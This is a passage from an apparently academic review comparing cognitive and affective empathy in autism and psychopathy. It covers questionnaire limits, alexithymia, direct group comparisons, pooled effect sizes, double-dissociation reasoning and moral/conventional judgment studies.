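According to Brett and colleagues, 91% of the studies that Fatima and Babu identified used questionnaires. Harrison, Brownlow and colleagues reviewed 19 such questionnaires in *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Nonautistic Adults*. They could not recommend five of them and found that the other 14 needed further evaluation.

Some of the problems are in the wording. One item asks whether respondents are "touched by" things they see, a figure of speech that some autistic people may take literally. Other items ask about social skill or reputation. The Empathy Quotient, one of the most widely used questionnaires, includes questions about whether other people praise the respondent's understanding of them. An autistic woman whose colleagues find her blunt will score lower on these questions, even if she lies awake worrying about her colleagues.

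PsyPost's *The extreme male brain theory of autism applies more strongly to females* describes an analysis of 34 studies with more than 1.2 million participants that used the Empathy Quotient. The questionnaire's total score combines recognising feelings with responding to them, so even a precise average from a sample this large doesn't show which of the two is lower.

The Perth scale avoids figures of speech, and Brett and colleagues tested whether autism changed how people answered particular items and found no meaningful bias. But this kind of test compares each item with the others, so it would miss a bias that affected them all. For example, the items don't specify whose emotions they refer to, and most people respondents meet are not autistic. If autistic people find non-autistic people harder to read, as the double empathy problem suggests, they might score lower on every item than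 they would if asked about autistic friends.

Respondents also can't compare their feelings directly with anyone else's. A man who feels a jolt at every sad news story may assume that everyone feels more, especially if people have told him all his life that he lacks empathy. Studies of very young children avoid self-report, but researchers then have to judge feelings from behaviour.

How empathy is measured may explain much of the apparent deficit. In 2025 Cusson, Meilleur, Bernhardt and Soulières published a meta-analysis of empathy in autism in *Clinical Psychology Review*. Briefly's *The Autism and Empathy Myth*, which appears to describe the same work, reports that it covered 226 studies with over 57,000 participants, and that the largest differences came from questionnaires that produce a single empathy score. It also reports that autistic people differed from others more in cognitive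 than in affective empathy, and that the affective difference was no longer significant in the best studies.

This is the most favourable pooled evidence for intact feeling, but the result may have lost significance in the smaller set of studies because the estimate became less precise. *The Empathy Deficit Isn't Ours*, from the advocacy blog Autism Answers Back, goes further and says that autistic people report as much concern as others when they can speak for themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the deficit of half a standard deviation Song and colleagues found on questionnaires, or with the lower concern the autistic students reported.

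### Alexithymia

Even if some autistic people do feel less in response to others, autism may not be the cause. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, a difficulty with one's own emotions, compared with no more than about 5% of people in community samples, according to *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The alexithymia hypothesis is that this difficulty reduces empathy, and that autistic people appear less empathic because so many of them have it.

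In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults while someone close to each participant received painful electric shocks. In both groups, people with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula. Once the researchers took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference to this response.

*People with autism can read emotions, feel empathy*, an article in The Transmitter, describes a more direct way to separate autism from alexithymia. The researchers measured empathy for pain in four groups: people with both, people with only autism, people with only alexithymia, and people with neither. If alexithymia is responsible for reduced empathy, autistic people without it should respond normally, and non-autistic people with it should not. The researchers concluded that people with autism can read emotions and feel empathy.

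The hypothesis also fits Brett and colleagues' finding that autistic people's scores on the Perth scale varied more for sharing both positive and negative emotions. If half the autistic group had a marked deficit and the other half had none, the group would have a lower average and more varied scores. But Brett and colleagues didn't measure alexithymia, and other differences, such as sensitivity to noise and touch, could also produce this pattern.

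There is also evidence against the alexithymia hypothesis. In *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* (Shah, Livingston and colleagues, 2019), autistic traits and alexithymia each predicted empathy independently, but autistic traits were the stronger predictor. Questionnaires on autistic traits include questions about communication and social skills, which may inflate their correlation with empathy questionnaires. Still, if alexithymia were the whole explanation, autistic traits should have added little.

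Wang and colleagues measured concern and distress separately in 713 Chinese university students with no history of mental illness. Students with more autistic traits reported more personal distress (r = 0.28) and slightly less concern (r = −0.13), even though students with more distress generally reported more concern.

Difficulty identifying one's own feelings accounted for about a third of the link between autistic traits and distress. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell where a feeling comes from may mistake another person's emotion for their own. A different part of alexithymia, the habit of attending to outward events instead of feelings, accounted for less than a fifth of the weak link between autistic traits and concern. The participants were students who answered questionnaires on one occasion, so the results can't show what caused what, or whether the same proportions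 apply to diagnosed autistic people.

Students with more alexithymia reported more personal distress (r = 0.34), so alexithymia doesn't simply dampen emotion. Accounting for it would therefore tend to reduce the excess distress in autism as well as any deficit, which would weaken the evidence for heightened feeling.

Alexithymia also makes self-report harder to interpret. A person who can't identify sadness in himself may deny that other people's sadness makes him sad, even when it does. His low score would reflect difficulty identifying the feeling rather than its absence. The insula results suggest that this difficulty doesn't fully explain the low scores, although in the psychopathy studies insula activity was a poor guide to how much people felt.

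### Whether alexithymia rescues "intact"

If the claim that autistic people have intact affective empathy is meant to describe them as a group, it can't be defended by attributing reduced empathy to alexithymia, because half of autistic people have alexithymia and their scores count towards the group's average. A teacher or clinician who assumed that every autistic person shares others' emotions to a typical degree would be wrong about some of them, whatever the cause.

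The alexithymia hypothesis could be right if it means that autism itself does not alter affective empathy. It has better support for resonance with pain than for concern, where alexithymia explained little in Wang's study. Statistical adjustment also assumes that alexithymia is separate from autism. If autism often causes alexithymia, adjusting for it removes part of autism's own effect.

Researchers who adjust affective empathy scores for alexithymia would also have to adjust cognitive empathy scores. Brett and colleagues cite research in which alexithymia also explained part of the autistic deficit in cognitive empathy. Adjusting only the affective scores would bias the results toward a double dissociation, which requires a large cognitive deficit in autism and no affective one.

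A fair test would compare autistic and non-autistic people who all have low alexithymia on both parts of the Multifaceted Empathy Test and on skin conductance. It would need about 100 people in each group, rather than the 18 that Bird and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an affective deficit of 0.4 standard deviations, the size that Campos and colleagues found in psychopathy.

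## Direct comparisons of the two conditions

Psychopathy and autism both seem to involve some deficit in cognitive and affective empathy, at least on some measures. Whether their profiles differ therefore depends on the size of each deficit, which is hard to compare across studies that used different tasks and comparison groups. A few researchers have avoided this problem by giving the same tasks to both groups, or by measuring psychopathic and autistic traits in the same people.

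### Callous boys and autistic boys

In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Alice Jones and four colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16. They used teachers' ratings to identify 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies (conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits) and 23 with conduct problems alone. Another 21 boys were autistic, and 31 from mainstream schools formed the comparison group.

The boys rated how much they would care about the results of hurting another boy, such as making him feel bad. They also rated how much fear, guilt and other emotions they would feel in various situations. The questions stated the other person's feelings outright, so autistic boys did not have to work them out. In one question, the boy has made fun of a quiet girl and she has cried.

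Two other tasks tested perspective-taking. In one, a false-belief story, a boy hides chocolate from a girl without realising that she is watching through the window, and participants said where he thinks she will look for it. In the other, participants described what animated triangles were doing, and scored higher if they mentioned intentions such as tricking.

Boys with psychopathic tendencies said that if they hurt someone to get what they wanted, they would care less about the victim's feelings than comparison boys said they would. They also expected to feel less bad about it than autistic boys did. The autistic boys' answers did not differ significantly from the comparison group's.

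| | Comparison | Conduct problems only | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief story (out of 14) | 13.93 | 13.65 | 14.00 | 13.20 |
| Intentions seen in triangles (out of 20) | 13.75 | 13.16 | 12.26 | 11.19 |
| Own fear (out of 4) | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.28 | 3.09 |
| Own guilt (out of 4) | 3.35 | 3.27 | 2.89 | 3.43 |

The autistic boys expected significantly more fear and felt significantly worse about hurting people than the boys with psychopathic tendencies, who did significantly better on the false-belief story. But the advantage on the story was less than one point out of 14. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies got full marks, so the story was too easy to show whether any of them had a mild difficulty.

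On the triangles, which were harder, the autistic boys scored significantly lower than the comparison group. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from either group. Their average was slightly closer to that of the autistic boys (1.07 points higher) than to that of the comparison boys (1.49 points lower). They were about 0.6 standard deviations behind the comparison group, more than twice the deficit in the 2023 meta-analysis of theory of mind. This estimate is rough, and the boys with psychopathic tendencies had a lower average IQ (87 against almost 100). Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Jones and colleagues' conclusion that such boys "are good at knowing what someone else is thinking".

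The affective result is firmer, but Jones and colleagues describe it as a difficulty in resonating with distress, which they did not measure. They measured how much the boys cared about a victim and feared for themselves. The boys with psychopathic tendencies also cared less about being punished and more about being the boss, so their answers may partly reflect a general indifference to consequences. Boys with conduct problems alone did not differ significantly from the comparison group on any of the tasks. This suggests that callousness matters more than bad behaviour, although these boys also behaved less badly than those with psychopathic tendencies.

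In *Empathy in children with autism and conduct disorder*, Schwenck, Mergenthaler and colleagues (2012) compared 55 autistic boys, 36 with conduct disorder and high callous-unemotional traits, 34 with conduct disorder and low callous-unemotional traits, and 67 others. They recruited the boys from clinics and tested how well they recognised emotions and took another person's perspective, and how much film clips moved them. The autistic boys had a deficit in cognitive empathy, and the boys with high callous-unemotional traits had one in emotional empathy. According to Maguire and colleagues, the boys with high callous-unemotional traits were less moved than every other group, including the autistic boys. This is the best support for the double dissociation from a direct comparison, because the emotional deficit appeared in the boys' reactions to films and not just in how they rated themselves.

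Later comparisons have supported the double dissociation less clearly. *Neural mechanisms of social-emotional dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder and conduct disorder* (Klapwijk, 2018) describes an imaging study of boys aged 15 to 19, of whom 23 were autistic, 23 had conduct disorder with callous traits and 33 had neither condition. On a questionnaire, the callous boys averaged 25.0 for affective empathy, far below the autistic boys (36.2) and the others (36.5). For cognitive empathy, the callous and autistic boys had almost identical averages (34.3 and 34.4), slightly but not significantly below the others (36.7). All three groups were also about equally good at identifying angry and fearful faces. Only the callous boys therefore had an affective deficit, but there was no cognitive deficit specific to the autistic boys.

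The scans showed more contrast between the groups. When the boys judged what a face expressed, the autistic group had weaker responses than both other groups in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low, central area at the front of the brain. When they judged their own reaction to the face, the callous group had weaker responses in the anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus, a strip at the side of the frontal lobe. Both clinical groups had weak amygdala responses during this second task. The autistic boys' weak response there is a difficulty for Blair's model, which locates the fault in psychopathy in the amygdala.

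Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, found no dissociation. In their study, 27 autistic adolescents, 17 with behavioural difficulties and 27 others watched videos of people talking about emotional events and continuously rated how each speaker felt. The researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though the group with behavioural difficulties had the lowest average accuracy. On a questionnaire, both clinical groups reported less cognitive empathy than the third group, but affective empathy did not differ significantly.

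This counts only weakly against the dissociation. Vilas and colleagues recruited the adolescents with behavioural difficulties through schools and community services, without access to their diagnoses, and not all of them were high in psychopathic traits. The group's affective scores were also about 0.65 standard deviations below the comparison group's, before any adjustment for age and gender. With 17 people, a difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance.

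Comparisons of diagnosed adults are even rarer. Maguire and colleagues list two papers that compare autistic men with psychopathic offenders, and both seem to describe the same 58 men. In the one described earlier, movement and touch areas of the brain responded weakly to almost every expression in the offenders, but only to laughter and disgust in the autistic men.

### Traits in the general population

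Most of the adult evidence comes from people with neither diagnosis who vary in psychopathic and autistic traits. In *Dissecting empathy* (2013), Patricia Lockwood and three colleagues tested 110 healthy adults aged 18 to 33. Participants described animated triangles as a test of perspective-taking. To measure affective resonance, they looked at emotional faces and rated their own feelings on a row of cartoon figures ranging from smiling to sad. The study then correlated performance on each task with participants' psychopathic and autistic traits.

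| | Resonance | Perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.258 | −0.046 |
| Autistic traits | −0.102 | −0.209 |

Only −0.258 and −0.209 were statistically significant, so the table looks like a double dissociation. Lockwood and colleagues concluded that psychopathic traits relate to problems with resonance but not perspective-taking, and that autistic traits show the opposite pattern.

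The conclusion doesn't follow, because a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. With 110 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 in either direction to be significant. If one trait correlated with resonance at −0.19 and another at −0.18, only the first would be significant, even though the difference between them is negligible. To claim that resonance is more closely tied to psychopathic traits than to autistic ones, we have to test the difference between −0.258 and −0.102.

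Lockwood and colleagues did not report this test, but they published the numbers needed to run it. The transformation used earlier for the power calculation turns the two correlations into −0.2640 and −0.1024, a difference of 0.1616. The standard error of this difference would be √(2/107) ≈ 0.137 if the correlations came from two separate samples of 110. But they come from the same people, whose psychopathic and autistic traits correlated at 0.244, which lowers the standard error to roughly √(2 × (1 − 0.244)/107) ≈ 0.119. A small further correction raises it to 0.1203.

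The difference is therefore 0.1616/0.1203 ≈ 1.34 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. For perspective-taking, the same calculation with −0.209 and −0.046 gives 1.39. The study does not show that either ability is more closely related to one set of traits than to the other.

However, all four correlations can be combined in a single, more powerful test. Put every score in standard units, then subtract each person's autistic traits from their psychopathic traits, and their perspective-taking from their resonance. If the profiles differ, people whose traits lean towards psychopathy should do relatively worse at resonance. The two tasks correlated at 0.399, so the correlation between the two differences is

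(−0.258 + 0.046 + 0.102 − 0.209) / √(2(1 − 0.244) × 2(1 − 0.399)) ≈ −0.24

with p ≈ 0.01. The data thus support a difference in profile, even though they can't show which of the two abilities is responsible for it. Nor do they show that anything is intact. The 95% confidence interval for psychopathic traits and perspective-taking runs from −0.23 to 0.14, which includes the small deficit in the 2023 meta-analysis. The interval for autistic traits and resonance runs from −0.28 to 0.09.

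The resonance task also can't distinguish sharing a person's anger from being frightened by it. Participants used cartoon figures to report only how good or bad they felt, and feeling bad at the sight of an angry face raised the resonance score in either case.

Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*, gave 884 college students questionnaires on psychopathic traits, autistic traits and three components of empathy: feeling what others feel (resonance), caring about it (concern) and knowing what it is. When the researchers held the other components constant, students with more psychopathic traits reported caring less about others' feelings, and those with more autistic traits reported knowing less about what others feel. Neither set of traits was independently linked to resonance.

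Among students who cared equally about others, psychopathic traits did not help predict resonance. Callous students might still share others' feelings less than most people do, if those who share less also tend to care less. The result fits the earlier finding that egocentric people lack concern more than resonance. It also suggests that the low concern autistic people report on questionnaires may partly follow from low cognitive empathy. But all the measures were self-reports, and some of the link between psychopathic traits and caring may again come from overlap between the questions used to measure them.

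Other measures of empathy don't rely on self-report. Helt, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *Patterns of Contagious Yawning and Itching Differ Amongst Adults With Autistic Traits*, showed 97 students videos of people yawning or scratching. Students with more autistic traits and those with more psychopathic traits both caught fewer yawns. For autistic traits, the link depended on how much students looked at the eyes in the video, and these students caught itches, which don't depend on eye contact, as often as other students. Students with more psychopathic traits also caught fewer itches. The two groups may therefore catch fewer yawns for different reasons. But contagious yawning may have little to do with empathy, since several earlier studies found no link between it and empathy scores.

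Skin conductance is closer to the response in Blair's model. One study reviewed by Maguire and colleagues tested 109 children aged 4 to 10. Boys with more callous-unemotional traits sweated less in response to sad and fearful material. Autistic traits were not linked to reduced sweating in boys, and neither set of traits was in girls.

Maguire and colleagues reviewed 36 studies, 22 of children and 14 of adults. They concluded that, in adults, psychopathy goes with reduced affective empathy and intact cognitive empathy, and autism with the opposite. The results for callous children were mixed, because several studies found reductions in both kinds of empathy. An earlier review, *Motor, Emotional, and Cognitive Empathy in Children and Adolescents* (2013), had also found impaired cognitive empathy in both autism and conduct disorder. The conclusion about adults relies heavily on studies of undiagnosed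 people in their early twenties. It also relies on non-significant results as evidence that an ability is intact, the mistake that the worked example illustrates.

### People with both

If the conditions involve separate deficits, one person could have both. *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (2006) is a study of 28 autistic boys chosen for their difficult and aggressive behaviour. The boys' psychopathic tendencies were unrelated to the severity of their autism or to their performance on tests of mind-reading. According to Maguire and colleagues, the boys with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising sadness, though not fear. The researchers proposed that a small number of autistic people suffer a "double hit", in which they also have a weak response to distress that their autism does not cause.

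With 28 boys, even an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to 0.37, so the study can't show that the two are unrelated. A study of 642 pairs of nine-year-old twins gives better evidence. It compared identical with non-identical twins to estimate how far the same genes influence psychopathic and autistic traits. The traits correlated moderately, but most of the genetic influence on psychopathic tendencies was not shared with autistic traits. However, both were associated with difficulty in attributing emotions, and shared genes explained most of those associations.

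Studies conflict on how the combination of callous and autistic traits affects empathy. In one study of 134 children with conduct problems, those high in both traits had the weakest affective empathy. In another, of 49 boys with similar problems, callous traits were less strongly linked to low affective empathy in boys with more autistic traits. Maguire and colleagues suggest that differences in the children's age and sex, or a poor measure of affective empathy, might explain the contradiction. The interaction in the larger study was only marginally significant, so the two studies may not actually conflict.

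Autistic and psychopathic traits occur together more often than chance would predict, at least on questionnaires. In a survey of 723 American adults, 74 scored above a cut-off for autistic traits, and 30% of these also scored above a cut-off for psychopathic traits, compared with 12% of the whole sample. Three studies of children found correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 between callous and autistic traits. These are probably too high, because the same parent filled in both questionnaires and two of the studies had chosen children partly for having low or high empathy. Correlations in adults are weaker, and some studies found none.

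Cueing children to look at the eyes of a face may help to distinguish the two sources of a low score. In a study of 171 children, this helped those with more callous traits to recognise fear but made those with more autistic traits worse at recognising emotions. The result for autistic traits disappeared once the researchers accounted for conduct problems, so it needs replicating.

### The pooled results side by side

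The table below combines the meta-analyses described earlier and expresses all results as differences measured in standard deviations. The overall results come from Fatima and Babu for autism and from Campos and colleagues for psychopathy. For the separate measures, the autism results come from Song, Nie and colleagues. The psychopathy results come from Song, Jones and colleagues for tasks and from Burghart and Mier for questionnaires. These last two meta-analyses reported correlations, which are converted here with g ≈ 2r/√(1 − r²).

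| | Autism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive empathy, overall** | −1.26 | −0.22 |
| **Affective empathy, overall** | −0.58 | −0.40 |
| Cognitive empathy, tasks | −0.62 | −0.25 |
| Cognitive empathy, questionnaires | −1.03 | −0.45 |
| Empathic concern, questionnaires | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Mostly personal distress, questionnaires | +0.60 | −0.28 |

In the two overall rows, the larger deficit is cognitive in autism and affective in psychopathy, as the double dissociation predicts. But the affective deficit in autism (0.58) is no smaller than the one in psychopathy (0.40). These numbers are inconsistent with the claim that affective empathy is impaired in psychopathy and spared in autism.

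The autism and psychopathy columns are not strictly comparable. Autism studies mostly compare people with and without a diagnosis, which tends to enlarge the differences, but "high in psychopathy" can mean anything from a checklist score of 30 to a high score on a questionnaire. Many offenders were also compared with other prisoners, which can hide a deficit that both groups share.

The measures also differ. The overall autism figures come mostly from questionnaires, and the overall affective scores for the two conditions may mix concern and personal distress in different proportions.

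Direct comparisons avoid many of these problems, and they reverse the order. In the studies by Jones, Schwenck, Klapwijk and their colleagues, the autistic boys had stronger affective responses than the callous boys. It would therefore be wrong to infer from 0.58 and 0.40 that autistic people feel less for others than people with psychopathy do. The evidence for a difference in cognitive empathy is less convincing, because the callous boys clearly outperformed the autistic boys only on a story that nearly everyone understood.

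### From two profiles to two systems

Many researchers take the double dissociation as evidence that cognitive and affective empathy depend on separate systems. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that such reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, never a proof, and that its strength depends on how well alternative explanations fit the evidence.

One alternative is that both tasks depend on a single ability, which is more severely impaired in one group. Davies explains, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, that this can produce opposite profiles if scores on the two tasks fall at different rates. Suppose that, as damage increases, affective scores fall quickly and then level off, while cognitive scores fall slowly and then steeply. A mildly impaired group would have the larger deficit in affective empathy, and a severely impaired group would have the larger deficit in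 cognitive empathy. The two overall rows of the table fit this pattern, with psychopathy as the mild case and autism as the severe one.

Ruling out a single ability behind both tasks requires each group to outperform the other on one of them. The direct comparisons suggest that autistic boys outperform callous boys on affective measures, which makes a single ability unlikely. The pooled totals alone could not have ruled it out.

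Even a perfect reversal, the textbook double dissociation, could come from a single variable, with the two conditions at opposite ends of its scale. That variable could be the strength of emotional reactions. If strong reactions made people concerned but too flustered to think about someone else's point of view, people who react very strongly would score like autistic people on the two tasks. People who barely react would score like people with psychopathy, and everyone else would fall in between.

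Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a problem they had analysed in 1988. Kadlec and van Rooij credit the 1988 analysis with showing that a stronger pattern, called a reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. In this pattern, the two scores rise together between some groups and move in opposite directions between others. It requires at least three groups, and no single scale can produce it.

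The small cognitive deficit in psychopathy is inconsistent with a strict double dissociation, but it also counts against a single scale with psychopathy and autism at opposite ends. Such a scale would still fit if people with psychopathy were as good as others at perspective-taking. Because they are slightly worse at it and also less concerned for others, they score lower than the general population on both cognitive and affective empathy. Autistic people have even lower cognitive scores than people with psychopathy but, in the direct comparisons, stronger affective responses. People with both sets of traits are also hard to place on such a scale.

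Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence. In *Two systems for empathy*, Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry tested 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 8 with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, 11 with damage further back and 34 healthy people. The ventromedial patients did worst on cognitive empathy, measured with a questionnaire and false-belief stories. The inferior frontal patients did worst on emotional empathy, measured with a questionnaire and photographs of eyes. These two groups differed significantly from each other on the combined score for each type of empathy, and their profiles across the two scores also differed significantly (p = 0.001).

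These are roughly the areas where Klapwijk reports weak responses in autistic boys and callous boys respectively. The match is encouraging, but the lesion study's emotional score is a poor measure of affective empathy because it combined concern and personal distress with the ability to name expressions, which is arguably cognitive. Most of the patients also had head injuries, which can cause damage that scans miss. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues allow that the two systems may partly overlap, since a double dissociation shows that each process can be impaired without the other, not that they normally work separately.

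Reasoning from brain injuries to autism and psychopathy is risky. Davies describes how studies of patients assume that damage removes a component and leaves the rest working as before. If an adult could once do both tasks and can no longer do one, the loss shows what the missing component did. But a child with autism or callous traits never had the standard system. The difference was present while the system was developing, and other abilities developed around it.

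A baby who seldom looks at faces gets less practice at reading expressions and later has fewer conversations about why people are upset, so by the age of ten he may have several deficits that all stem from one. Helt and colleagues note that researchers have proposed something like this for both conditions, because autistic children and children with callous traits both tend to make less eye contact early in life. The different adult profiles could then start from a similar difference in infancy, and cognitive and affective empathy could have depended on each other in childhood even if they look separate in adults.

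Group averages also make the two conditions harder to compare. Davies cites the argument that a group average is meaningless unless every patient has the same damage, which is why neuropsychologists often study single cases. The same concern applies here because autistic people differ in alexithymia and psychopathy has different variants.

A dissociation also does not reveal what the separate parts are. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system with known components and argued that double dissociations typically would not reveal those components. Similarly, cognitive and affective empathy could dissociate in autism and psychopathy because of differences in attention, learning or anxiety, which the labels "cognitive" and "affective" do not describe.

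## Which component moral judgment depends on

Autistic people and people with psychopathy differ more clearly in how they respond to someone else's distress than in how well they work out what others think. Comparing their moral judgments may therefore show what those judgments require. If people need perspective-taking to see that an act is wrong, autistic people should have trouble seeing it. If people need an emotional response to the victim, those with psychopathy should have more trouble.

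### Pulling hair and wearing pyjamas

In the moral/conventional task, participants hear about violations of moral rules, such as pulling another child's hair, and of conventional rules, such as coming to school in pyjamas. They say whether each act was wrong, and then whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that children as young as three accept the teacher's permission for conventional violations such as talking in class, but not for hitting or pulling hair. The task's designers also expected people to rate moral violations as more serious and to explain why they are wrong by referring to the victim's welfare.

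In 1995 Blair gave the task to patients in psychiatric hospitals who, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, were legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". They struggled to tell the two kinds of violation apart. A year later he tested two groups of autistic children, one that passed false-belief tasks and one that failed them, and both groups drew the distinction. On this evidence, moral judgment depends on an emotional response and does not require theory of mind. Grant and colleagues (2005) suggest that a bodily response to distress, which Blair later found in autistic children, may be enough to make the distinction.

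The psychopathic patients said that conventional violations would be wrong even with permission. We would expect the opposite mistake, because someone who sees hair-pulling as just another broken rule should say that a teacher can permit it. Blair thought that the patients were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. He may be right, but then their answers reveal little about their moral views. Levy points out that the answers could also mean that these patients regard every rule as a moral one.

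### Sorting the violations

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the incentive to call every act wrong. They told 109 offenders that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

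A study of this size would detect a correlation of 0.3 almost 90% of the time, so the result is good evidence against a large deficit. But such a study would detect a correlation of 0.126, the size of the deficit in theory of mind, only about 25% of the time.

Levy makes a different objection, that Aharoni and colleagues asked what most people would think, whereas Blair had asked the patients what they themselves thought. A prisoner might know which acts others call immoral and see no reason of his own to avoid them, just as an anthropologist can correctly report that a community considers it wrong to whistle at night without sharing that belief. The offenders also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier, and the more intelligent offenders did better at it.

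Some of the checklist's separate facets did predict performance. Levy emphasises that offenders with more of the affective traits, such as lack of remorse, did worse, as expected if an emotional deficit makes the distinction harder to draw. However, testing several facets makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. In another study Levy describes, young people with high psychopathy scores could tell which violations were moral but did not reliably treat their wrongness as independent of authority. This suggests that they had learned the categories without using the usual reason for distinguishing them.

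*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that addresses Levy's objection more directly. Some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits merely misunderstood society's standards, the traits should have been equally related to both kinds of answer. If they understood the standards but didn't share them, the traits should have been related only to the personal answers. The results suggested that both misunderstanding and disagreement contribute. The participants were American online workers, so the balance between the two may be different among prisoners.

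### Dilemmas, reasons and values

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled studies of two measures of moral judgment other than the moral/conventional task, with 4,376 participants in 27 samples. In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. In tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, people might read about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank reasons for and against stealing it. Those who emphasise general principles, such as human rights, score higher than those who emphasise self-interest.

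People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more atypical answers overall (r = 0.14, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, and the second was not significant. Both are close to the correlation between psychopathic traits and poor theory of mind, so their size is not evidence that the atypical answers stem from problems with affective rather than cognitive empathy.

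Even 0.14 may be too high, because published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, though this difference narrowly missed significance. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67, and the type of sample explained little of this variation. Associations with different psychopathic traits may partly cancel out, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four facets of the checklist had contrasting relationships with moral decisions.

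The result for dilemmas may not reflect a deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted sacrificing one person to save several as the atypical answer, but many utilitarian philosophers would call it correct. People may also choose it for reasons that have little to do with their moral views. Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated what people would do from what they thought acceptable, and found that only what they would do varied with psychopathic traits.

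Marshall and colleagues also analysed nine samples of people (4,294 in total) who had completed a questionnaire about which considerations matter to their moral judgments. A minus sign means that people with more psychopathic traits gave the consideration less weight.

| Consideration | Pooled r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.26 | −0.31 to −0.21 |
| Fairness | −0.17 | −0.25 to −0.08 |
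| Purity | −0.15 | −0.19 to −0.10 |
| Authority | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.05 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.02 |

Marshall and colleagues write that the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than the others. But its confidence interval does not overlap those for purity and loyalty, so it is stronger than those two. This fits the view that psychopathy mainly affects the part of morality that concerns victims. It is also close to what the empathy questionnaires had already shown, because someone who cares little about suffering will naturally say that suffering matters little to what is right.

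Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that the usual dilemmas miss the deficit because people can answer them from abstract principles. They asked separately about frightening people and about injuring them. In their community samples, psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about physical harm. Blair's account of distress predicts this kind of narrow deficit, which could also explain why broader tests find so little impairment, since most concern death and injury.

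### Distress without a wrong

Autistic children who draw the moral/conventional distinction may simply be reacting to distress. Pulling someone's hair makes them cry and wearing pyjamas doesn't, so a child who dislikes seeing others cry could give the right answers without making a moral judgment. The teacher's permission wouldn't change this, because hair-pulling would still hurt.

In *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) tested this with a story in which someone cries but nobody has done anything wrong. James and Tammy each have a biscuit, and James wants both. The teacher says that anyone may eat their own biscuit. Tammy eats hers, and James cries. A child who thinks any action that makes someone cry is bad should say that Tammy did something bad.

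The researchers told this story, along with others about hair-pulling and pyjamas, to 17 autistic children and 15 typically developing four- and five-year-olds. The autistic children averaged about twelve years old but had the vocabulary of five-year-olds, and none had passed both of two standard false-belief tasks. Both groups judged Tammy far more favourably than the hair-puller. They evidently considered whether James had any right to complain, rather than judging by reflex.

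The results gave less support to the moral/conventional distinction itself. With the teacher's permission, both groups averaged −0.41 for hair-pulling and 0 for wearing pyjamas, on a scale from −1 (wrong) to 1 (fine). The strongest evidence for the distinction would have been permission making a significantly larger difference to one kind of violation than to the other, but it did not. Most of the autistic children also missed the second session, so they heard only one story of each type.

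Leslie and colleagues argue that basic moral judgment develops partly independently of theory of mind. In one of their experiments, 19 autistic children judged a girl who hit a classmate over a toy bear, or one who shared her sweets with a classmate who had none. Their judgments resembled those of four- and five-year-olds, although only one of the 19 passed both false-belief tasks. Their false-belief scores had almost no correlation with their judgments (r = 0.06), but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 19 children the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.50.

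The autistic children could have learned that hitting is wrong and that people may eat their own biscuits, much as Levy thinks people with psychopathy learn what others call immoral. Correct answers alone can't show whether a child cares about the victim or only knows a rule. Some later evidence suggests that autistic adults rely less on victims' welfare, at least when explaining their judgments. In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, autistic adults could not give appropriate explanations based on welfare. They also rated conventional and disgusting violations as more serious than other adults did, and those with poorer theory of mind tended to give higher ratings. Autistic adults may therefore know that an act is wrong but find it harder to judge how wrong it is or explain why.

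### When intention matters

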